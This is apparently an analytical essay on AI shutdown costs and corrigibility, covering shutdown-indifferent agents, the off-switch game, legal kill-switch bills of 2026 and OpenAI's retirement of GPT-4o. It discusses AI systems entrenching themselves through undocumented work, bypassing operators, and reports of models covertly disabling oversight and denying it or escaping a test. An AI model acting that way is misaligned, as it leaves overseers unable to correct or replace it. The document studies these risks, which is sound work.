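A later proposal, the one Thorstad criticises for reducing performance, would remove the preference. Developers would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down. The agent might prefer a one-month run with more deliveries to one with fewer, and likewise for two-month runs, but it would have no preference between any one-month run and any two-month run. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid games. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

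Given some further assumptions about how competent agents choose, an agent of this kind never pays a cost to change how long it is likely to run. Suppose the dispatch AI cares only about deliveries and is deciding, just before a warning, whether to move the records into its own format. (The delivery numbers are made up for illustration.)

| | Deliveries if shut down this month | Deliveries if shut down next month | Chance of lasting until next month | Expected deliveries |
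|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ordinary files | 100 | 300 | 0.2 | 140 |
| Move to a format that wastes time | 90 | 280 | 0.8 | 242 |
| Move to a format that speeds up planning | 110 | 330 | 0.8 | 286 |

An AI that maximised expected deliveries would accept even the wasteful format, because the AI would probably last longer with it. The agent in the proposal compares deliveries separately for each length of run. It rejects the wasteful format, which delivers less no matter when the shutdown comes, and adopts the faster one, which delivers more. Adopting the faster format still raises the agent's chance of surviving the warning from 0.2 to 0.8, although it gave that no weight. If a format made no difference to deliveries, the agent might adopt it or not, so the proposal does not rule out entrenchment that leaves deliveries unchanged.

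The proposal's defenders accept that such an agent could block a shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient. They suggest providing several ways to shut the agent down, since it is unlikely to block all of them by chance. This reduces the risk of accidental obstruction, but it doesn't help when people depend on the agent. If the freight company installed ten switches, using any of them would still cost it 8 million dollars a year.

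### The off-switch game

Other researchers have studied when an AI would have a positive reason to let people decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action. Let Uₐ be how much better off the human would be if the robot took that action than if it shut down. The human knows Uₐ, but the robot knows only the probability of each possible value.

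The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling the off-switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is the human's benefit.

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it continue |
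|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | Uₐ |
| Act at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the action go ahead when Uₐ is positive and stops it when Uₐ is negative. Waiting therefore yields the average of Uₐ with every negative value replaced by 0, written E[max(Uₐ, 0)]. Switching itself off yields 0, so waiting is better by the whole of that amount. Acting at once yields E[Uₐ], which includes the bad outcomes that the human would have stopped, so waiting is better by E[max(−Uₐ, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait is its advantage over the better alternative, which is the smaller of these two quantities:

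Δ = min{E[max(Uₐ, 0)], E[max(−Uₐ, 0)]}.

Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks its action could either help or harm. Suppose Uₐ is equally likely to be 3 or −1. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and waiting yields 1.5. The robot waits even though it expects the action to do good, because it will learn from the human's answer whether Uₐ is 3 or −1.

This reasoning works only if the robot is uncertain about Uₐ and the human is competent. If the robot already knows Uₐ, it gains nothing by asking, and any chance that the human will answer wrongly is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a prominent off-switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because a robot with little idea of what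 people want is not much use to them.

Later versions of the game keep the main result but narrow the conditions under which it holds. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns the human's preferences from a set of choices. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who know different things. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI knows only which version the deletion code will work on. Even though the human is perfectly rational, the two do better overall if the AI sometimes acts without waiting for the human.

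### Adding a shutdown cost

The game sets the value of a shutdown to 0, so k does not appear in it, but k is easy to add back. In the dispatch example, the action is carrying on after the warning, which costs the company the expected harm h, while a shutdown costs it k. The value of carrying on relative to a shutdown is therefore Uₐ = k − h, and a rise in k makes carrying on look better to both the manager and the AI.

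The figures here are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year, with a harmless year with the AI counted as zero. As before, h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and the manager knows its value but the AI does not. Going ahead costs the company 5 on average, and if the AI switches itself off, the company loses k. If the AI defers, the manager picks the smaller loss, and the average result is −(k − k²/20).

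| Shutdown cost k | Defer to the manager | Go ahead | Switch itself off | Gain from deferring over going ahead | Gain from deferring over switching itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.8 | −5 | −2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −3.75 | −5 | −5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | −4.8 | −5 | −8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Deferring to the manager is the AI's best option in every case. The advantage of deferring over going ahead is also the off-switch's value to the company, because this AI has no interests apart from the company's. That advantage shrinks from 3.2 to 0.2 as k rises from 2 to 8, so at k = 8 the AI has little reason to defer rather than go ahead without asking. Deferring beats the next best option by an equally small margin at k = 2, but there the next best option is for the AI to switch itself off.

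A small inconvenience could then change the AI's choice. Benavoli and colleagues show that when communication has a cost, the robot should defer only if the expected benefit is at least as large as that cost. Suppose trucks stand idle while the AI waits for an answer, at a cost of 0.5. At k = 8, deferring now yields −5.3 and going ahead yields −5, so the AI goes ahead without asking. At k = 2, deferring yields −2.3 and switching off yields −2, so the AI switches itself off. It waits for the manager only if k is between about 3.2 and 6.8. Mistakes by the manager have a similar effect. If the manager chooses wrongly at a fixed rate, going ahead at k = 8 becomes better than deferring once that rate passes about 6%, even with no delay. A manager who can no longer read the company's records will probably make more mistakes.

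This is a problem for the view that dependence is harmless as long as the AI doesn't interfere. An AI that goes ahead without asking has bypassed its operator. At k = 8 it does so with the same aims that would have led it to wait at k = 5, because greater dependence has changed which action best serves those aims. So even someone who cares only about interference has a reason to keep k down.

The same model gives the narrow view some support if the AI also chooses the record format, one move before the game begins. After a warning, the company can expect to earn 10.2 million dollars at k = 2 and 7.2 million at k = 8, so the new format costs it 3 million in any year that brings a warning. If warnings come one year in ten, the format has to be worth about 0.3 million a year for the company to break even. An AI that wanted only what was best for the company, and looked this far ahead, would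 create the dependence only if the format was worth more than that on average. Otherwise it would leave the records in ordinary files.

An AI that always defers leaves the decision about shutdown to someone else. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* points out that this helps only if people can judge when an AI should be shut down and act on that judgement, and that they may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. On the narrow view, that temptation is a weakness in the operator, and the AI has done nothing wrong by being useful enough that people want to keep it.

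### Intent and outcome in definitions of corrigibility

Researchers who define corrigibility disagree about how much of this an AI should have to prevent. Thornley notes that his requirements are weaker than the four-part account by Soares and colleagues. Thorstad requires even less. He sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of control, and he drops the ban on causing a shutdown. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

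*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a narrow and a broad definition of corrigibility. In the narrow sense, a corrigible system cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it, and the dispatch AI does that. In the broad sense, a corrigible system helps to keep them informed and in control. Whether the dispatch AI meets the broad definition depends on details that the narrow one leaves out, such as whether it told the manager how the new format would affect the cost of replacing the AI. An AI that did so would have a much better claim to be corrigible than one that changed the format and said nothing, even if neither wished to survive.

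Some definitions depend only on the final outcome. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a time or improperly influence the decision, and contrasts its definition with Carey and Everitt's stronger one. It adds that treating only harmless shutdowns as safe could include something like their condition of caution.

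Hudson keeps a definition of corrigibility based on accepting changes, but acknowledges that an AI that meets it may still prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else. He suggests closing this gap with separate incentives for conservative actions. Keeping the two separate seems sensible, as long as somebody supplies those incentives. An operator that buys a system certified as corrigible in his sense may still be unable to afford to replace it.

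### From useful to pursued

Much of the worry about power-seeking AI systems starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

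He argues that none of these claims establishes the next. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people want some money or influence without wanting to rule the world.

Thorstad applies the same criticism to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their mathematical model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. But we can learn little about the goals that training will give an agent by counting the goals it might have had. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep. By the theorem's way of counting, most goals would then favour entering that network. So either designers have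 an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or the count is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

The argument bears on shutdown costs mainly where it moves from what is useful to an AI to what the AI pursues. Staying in use would help an AI with nearly any task, and being expensive to replace would help it stay in use. But this doesn't show that the dispatch AI moved the records to make itself expensive to replace, a claim that needs evidence about this particular AI. The step to catastrophe matters much less here, because a company can depend ruinously on an AI without any danger to humanity.

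The comparison with robbing a bank doesn't suit entrenchment very well, though. A robber has to override some strong scruples, while the secretary in Shleifer and Vishny's example, who keeps the files in a way that nobody else can follow, may hardly notice any. Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and says that he hopes to be paid every month. Making oneself hard to replace seems closer to wanting a salary than to robbery, so an agent's other values may do little to prevent this. His argument also doesn't cover dependence that arises without anyone pursuing it.

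### The faster, undocumented solution

The narrow view is hardest to defend when an agent never aims at survival but always chooses the undocumented solution because it is slightly faster. Suppose the dispatch AI works this way for several years, filling the company's systems with undocumented routing shortcuts and special arrangements for particular customers, until nobody else can follow them and k has reached 8. None of its choices had anything to do with shutdown, yet the company is in the position a scheming agent would have wanted.

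*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for what such an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to take a different action that guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

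If the dispatch AI were guaranteed to be just as hard to replace after using the documented solution, it would still choose the undocumented one because it is faster. If the documented solution were equally fast, the AI would have no reason to avoid it. By this test, the AI intends the speed, and the dependence is a side effect. An operator could try a version of this test by offering the AI both solutions at equal speed. If it kept choosing the undocumented one, something other than speed would explain the choice, though perhaps only habit. Ward and colleagues can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour only if they assume that it adapts well when circumstances change, and an AI acting from a habit left over from training may not adapt at all.

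Defenders of the narrow view can reply that this AI has a design fault, because its developers rewarded speed and did not penalize leaving things undocumented. If the shortcuts save the company $50,000 a year and the resulting dependence costs it $300,000, as in the earlier estimate, the AI is simply doing its job badly. On this view, the developers should correct what they reward and would waste their time looking for a hidden wish to survive.

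This reply seems right about the AI's reasons, but it is harder to defend if the AI can see where its choices are leading. Ward and colleagues distinguish their definition of intent from what lawyers call indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. Under indirect intent, an AI that knows it is becoming irreplaceable and carries on does intend that result. An AI that can explain why undocumented work is hard to hand over presumably knows enough to qualify. People who hold the narrow view therefore have to say whether knowledge is enough. If they decide that it is, many by-products will count as power-seeking.

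The choice of word doesn't affect q, but it does affect who should answer for the problem, since a design fault is plainly the developer's. It also implies a prediction about what will happen when the company tries to fix the problem. Suppose the company orders the AI to document all its work from now on, as well as its old shortcuts. An AI that only cared about speed will comply, and k will fall. An AI that wanted to stay in use may comply just as thoroughly but find another way to make itself hard to replace, such as winning the personal loyalty of the company's customers. The company won't be able to tell the two apart by checking the documentation, so it would have to work out again, a year or so later, what a shutdown would cost.

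## The view that dependence is the operator's responsibility

The freight company did not replace the dispatchers who left, and it kept no readable copy of its records. People who hold the operator responsible see these as ordinary management failures, like those of companies that come to depend on their payroll software or a single supplier. They think asking what the AI wanted only delays fixing them.

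Much of this view's appeal is practical. An operator can estimate k from its accounts and staffing, whereas nobody can yet read an AI's motives reliably. The view also places responsibility on the party able to limit dependence, because only the freight company decides how many dispatchers to employ.

The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot told the news agency AFP in 2026 that whoever deploys an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power, according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. He expects this to become harder as businesses and institutions embed AI in their work, because legitimate functions would stop too, at a cost he called "enormous" but did not quantify. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, warned in the same article that the debate about kill switches can encourage the misleading idea that the greatest danger is an AI with a will of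 its own. He thinks the more concrete risk is our growing dependence on such systems. Papernot's point also extends beyond a single company, since cutting off a shared computing service would hurt operators who had received no warning about their own systems.

The view assumes that operators can see dependence building up. If the dispatch AI chose the record format, wrote the documentation and drafts the reports on how easily the company could replace it, the manager may discover the dependence only when trying to replace it. *The Law of Stop* cites experiments in which AI models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. Defenders of the view can answer that this makes the operator's duty stricter, because a company that can't trust its information should test its fallback instead of asking the AI about it.

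### What a legal duty to stop would require

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez argues that stopping a dangerous machine is an institutional practice, of which the switch is only one part. The law has to settle what people can stop and at what risk, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. An escalator is simple because anyone who sees a person fall may press the red button. An AI agent is much harder because its developer, the company using it and the firm that runs the servers each control part of it, and none of them can stop all of it.

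A chemical plant's situation is more like the freight company's, because stopping the plant can do damage. Cutting the power while material is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction may cause the chemical release the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance, with sensors and valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state. The law requires the owner to maintain these protections and show that they are adequate. In effect, the owner has to reduce in advance the damage that an emergency stop could do.

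AI law contains little of this. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. One of the seven, the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". It also requires companies to suspend their use of such a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. But the Act does not define a safe state, and a dispatch AI could have a button that halts it cleanly even if pressing it would cost the company 8 million dollars a year.

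Perez proposes two layers of reform. One would make stopping possible, through a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it, emergency powers over computing infrastructure, and access for supervisors to the evidence. The other would prepare for stops that fail or come too late, and it includes fallbacks that work without AI. He illustrates the need for them with an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over several days, and meanwhile the population has no other supply. (Something similar happened without any AI in September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.)

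Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, he attributes this to a lack of either legal authority or technical capacity. An operator that had both but found stopping too expensive fits neither category, so these figures don't show how often cost was the reason.

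### Remedies and their effect on the shutdown cost

Most remedies work by raising S, the company's earnings after a shutdown. A maintained fallback does this directly. If the freight company kept enough dispatchers practiced in the work and a current copy of the records that they could read, k would be 2 instead of 8. The remaining 2 is the value delivered, which the dispatchers cannot replace.

Open formats and written records cost less, because nobody has to stand by. They would not bring k down to 2 alone, since inexperienced people would still be assigning the trucks, but a new team or system would learn the work sooner. Shleifer and Vishny describe a similar difference between managers' contracts. A company keeps the benefit of an explicit contract after the manager who signed it has left, but it may lose the benefit of an unwritten understanding that rests on the manager's reputation.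 They predict that managers will put too little in writing.

A second supplier could bring k below 2, because another AI might also replace some of the value delivered. If the company could earn 11.5 million dollars a year with a rival system, k would be 0.5. This works only if the rival system can read the records and the warning doesn't also apply to it. Two products built on the same model may share the same fault, and a government order against that model would stop both.

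Practice shutdowns show whether a fallback still works. Dispatchers forget routes and copies of records go out of date, so a k recorded as 2 may have risen back towards 8. A day of practice would cost the freight company about $5,500 with a working fallback and about $22,000 without one, so the company can use the cost of the exercise to measure k.

People may also be more willing to use a switch they are familiar with. *The Law of Stop* recounts how, in February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, and even pilots, who must break off a landing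 if their approach is unstable, do so in only about 3% of such cases.

A staged shutdown into a safe state prevents the damage of stopping abruptly. If the dispatch AI stops abruptly, somebody has to deal with the trucks on the road and the half-made bookings. Staging would spare the company those first chaotic days, but it wouldn't help in the following months, when the company has to manage without the AI. A staged shutdown also takes time, and any harm the AI is causing continues until the shutdown is finished.

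A notice period can cover those months. If the AI's supplier has to give six months' notice before withdrawing it, the company can recruit dispatchers and convert its records while the AI is still running. Notice is little help in an emergency, though. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them had been public for only three days, which left little time for anyone to become dependent on it. The same order would have done far more damage after three years.

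Preventing dependence is usually easier than repairing it, and companies have long had rules that limit managers' investments. Shleifer and Vishny note that head offices cap what a division can invest and often require projects to earn more than the company's cost of capital. They see these rules as a defence against managers who favour projects no one else can run. Crude rules make sense because a board can often tell that a project has made the company more dependent on a manager, even when it can't tell whether the project was worthwhile.

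An operator could apply the same idea by demanding a larger saving from any change that makes its AI harder to replace. The freight company would then have rejected the new record format unless the format clearly saved more than the company expected the dependence to cost. Shleifer and Vishny accept that such rules also block some good projects. They add that a board can avoid much of the trouble by choosing the right manager, since a chief executive with a background in railways will tend to invest in railways. Similarly, a company choosing between two dispatch AIs might prefer the one that works from ordinary files, even if it is slightly slower.

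### What a fallback is worth

The dispatch example gives a price that the company should be willing to pay for a fallback. After a warning, as before, it bears the smaller of h and k. (All figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year.)

| | No fallback (k = 8) | Fallback (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm tolerated | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Cost of shutdowns | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
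| Expected loss per warning | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The fallback lowers the expected loss from 4.8 million dollars to 1.8 million, so it saves more than it costs if its cost is below 3.0 million dollars per warning, or 0.3 million a year if warnings come one year in ten.

The average cost of shutdowns is the same in both columns, because with the fallback the company switches the AI off four times as often but each shutdown costs a quarter as much. The whole saving comes from harm that the company no longer tolerates.

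### Why operators may spend too little

An operator that does not bear the harm therefore has little reason to pay for a fallback. Suppose half of the harm falls on other people, such as drivers who share the road with badly scheduled trucks. The company now compares k with half of h. At k = 8 it never switches the AI off, because its share of the harm can't exceed 5, and its average loss is 2.5. At k = 2 it switches the AI off when h is above 4, and its average loss is 1.6. The fallback saves the company 0.9 million dollars per warning and saves everyone else 2.1 million. If the fallback cost 2 million per warning, the company would not buy it, even though it would save 3 million in total.

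Even an operator that bears all the harm may put off paying for a fallback. If warnings come one year in ten, a manager who stays for five years has a 59% chance of leaving before the first one. Until then, the fallback appears in the accounts only as a cost. A rival without a fallback can charge less, and customers may not know which company has prepared.

A fallback can also fail when many companies need it at once. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few advanced models. If one of those models stopped, these companies might all try to hire the same dispatchers. Guccione advises companies to list the critical processes that rely on AI and the AI supplier for each, and to plan fallbacks for the most important processes.

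Some evidence suggests that organisations have not prepared for shutdown. ITPro reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figure measures whether organisations can shut an agent down, not whether they can manage without it. But an organisation that has never tested a shutdown has probably not rehearsed what to do afterwards.

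Some companies now ask AI vendors for shutdown rights in their contracts, as the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. These rights let a customer stop the vendor's system, but the customer still has to keep its business running without it.

### The 2026 kill-switch proposals

The law could correct this underspending by requiring fallbacks, or by making operators pay for the harm their systems do to others. The main American kill-switch proposals of 2026, none of which is law, concentrate on the power to stop an AI system. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reports that some members of Congress want certain AI companies to preserve a kill switch, but that there is no clear consensus on what final legislation should contain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

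The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. That company would have to keep the ability to stop the system producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction or unintended behaviour that kills ten people. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

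The bill contains much less about the harm a shutdown could cause. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as moving dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the system, but does not have to adopt any of them. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm to users. The company only has to notify users, where practicable, of the order and its likely effect on them.

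Graduated measures would address part of Papernot's concern, because suspending one account does not interrupt anyone else's work. They would do little to help the freight company if the order covered the whole model. The bill also would not make the company prepare, since Bhargava reads it as aimed at the developers of advanced models and the firms that first build systems on them.

Other proposals differ in who would control the switch. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but leave its use to the companies, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Ban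 Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems, which it defines partly by their ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut them down. An AI that shuts down when told to would not meet that criterion, even if the shutdown bankrupted its operator.

| Proposal | Power to stop | Cost of stopping | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
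| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep the capability; Homeland Security may order its use | Officials must consider backups and disruption when writing rules | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce may issue emergency orders | No fallback duty reported | Introduced in the House; revisions under discussion |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Companies install the switch and decide when to use it | No fallback duty reported | Senate blocked fast passage on 16 September |
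| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for controlling AI agents | No fallback duty reported | Introduced in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibits certain systems outright | No fallback duty reported | Introduced in both chambers |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends. The event that prompted the bill was a test that OpenAI's models broke out of, hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that event, because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

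*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in current proposals, which focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The paper ranks possible responses, from monitoring up to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid, which comes last because it is the least precise and the most expensive. Disconnection may also fail, since in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power that protects customers from a power cut can therefore also keep an AI running when somebody is trying to stop it.

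Who can order a shutdown and what it costs need to be considered together. Suppose the freight company bears only a fifth of the harm. Its share never exceeds 2 million dollars, so it never has a reason to switch the AI off, even with a fallback. Now suppose a regulator could order the shutdown and gave equal weight to all the harm and to the company's shutdown cost. The table shows the expected loss per warning to the company and everyone else combined, in illustrative millions of dollars.

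| | No fallback (k = 8) | Fallback (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The regulator decides | 4.8 | 1.8 |

Giving the regulator authority saves 0.2 million dollars, and requiring a fallback saves nothing. Doing both saves 3.2 million.

A regulator that weighs disruption but cannot require a fallback may also reward companies for making a shutdown ruinous instead of preparing for one. In this example, a company with k = 2 loses about 1.6 million dollars per warning, because the regulator often switches its AI off. If k were 10, the regulator would never switch the AI off, and the company would lose only 1.0 million, its one-fifth share of the average harm. The AI Kill Switch Act asks officials to consider the disruption, which is sensible only if operators also have to reduce it.

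### The case against a mandated switch

A mandated switch could itself cause disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could stop overnight, and that officials could do economic harm by using the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's request for fast passage, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

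Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The article describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it could have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure.

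The fear that someone could hijack a switch has some basis. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. *The Law of Stop* also describes a stranger who got an AI agent to shut itself down and delete its files just by changing his display name to match the owner's and ordering it to.

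These are good reasons to restrict who can use a switch, to check their identity and to let companies appeal. They are weaker reasons for having no switch, because even without a government order, suppliers can withdraw their models and systems can fail. Barlet expects clear rules to make companies more willing to invest in AI, and he advises them to avoid depending on a single provider. A fallback would also make a mistaken shutdown less disruptive.

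## Whether high replacement costs keep AI systems running

If dependence is a form of power, AI systems that people depend on should tend to stay in use even after someone decides to remove them. The dispatch example relies on this assumption, but in practice the person who decides to remove a system may not be the one harmed by losing it. Two removals provide a rough test. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model with devoted users. In February 2026 the US Defense Department told its staff to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, which they had built into their intelligence and targeting software. Both models were eventually removed, but neither removal went as planned.

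### OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently did not expect users to grieve for GPT-4o, since it had the model write its own eulogy for the launch demonstration.

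Willison (2025) pointed out the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that users had no notice period. When an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it. OpenAI did this partly to spare people a confusing menu of models. Protests began within hours, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. The reversal was probably easy, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers and only had to offer it in ChatGPT again.

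GPT-4o then stayed for another six months, although OpenAI knew of problems with it. In October Altman said publicly that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. He still promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being. Of the two cases, this comes closest to a system being kept running despite a warning because people would miss it. By late September, however, ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, Wu notes. In the terms of the dispatch example, that lowers h without incurring k.

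OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did, despite petitions with more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth and creative range that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also retired the model because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

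The figure of 0.1% understates the demand, because by then only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. The Journal calculated that the remaining users could number in the hundreds of thousands. As an illustration, if 500,000 users each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, though many presumably stayed. The loss would have been larger in August, when the model had just stopped being everyone's default. Altman's remark about watching usage suggests that OpenAI meant to wait until removing the model would cost less. OpenAI also worked to lower that cost by changing the newer models.

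Developers who had built GPT-4o into their own products kept it longer. The dates in the table come from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page for developers and from the announcements about ChatGPT.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | Shutdown date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT, first attempt | None | 7 August 2025, reversed within days | None |
| In ChatGPT, second attempt | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
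| Developers' version matching ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| Developers' original version of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| Developers' last two dated text versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

Companies and universities could also keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The individual users who were most attached to the model therefore had the least time to adjust. Developers also had reason to complain, because OpenAI gave them three months' notice for the last versions. It promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. One developer objected on OpenAI's forum to a shutdown "without required notice", but the thread had drawn 200 views and no replies by mid-November.

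### What users said they would lose

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first protest by collecting the English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. There were 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read all of them and marked which of ten categories each one fitted. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence, most of them written by people who had built their working routines around the model. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6.3% expressed both, so roughly a third expressed at least one. Most posts fitted none of the ten categories.

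Attachment was twice as common as practical dependence, and it may be harder to relieve. Someone who used GPT-4o to draft advertisements could try a rival product, but no rival could replace Rui, a chatbot whose user wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai found that few posters mentioned moving to another service. Such grief is also dependence in the strict sense of N − S, because a person who had never met Rui would have nothing to mourn.

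OpenAI's way of removing the model may have made the protest worse. Lai found that 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts that described the change as forced on users, but there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that people object partly to having no say, in which case an operator can reduce protest by changing how it carries out a shutdown.

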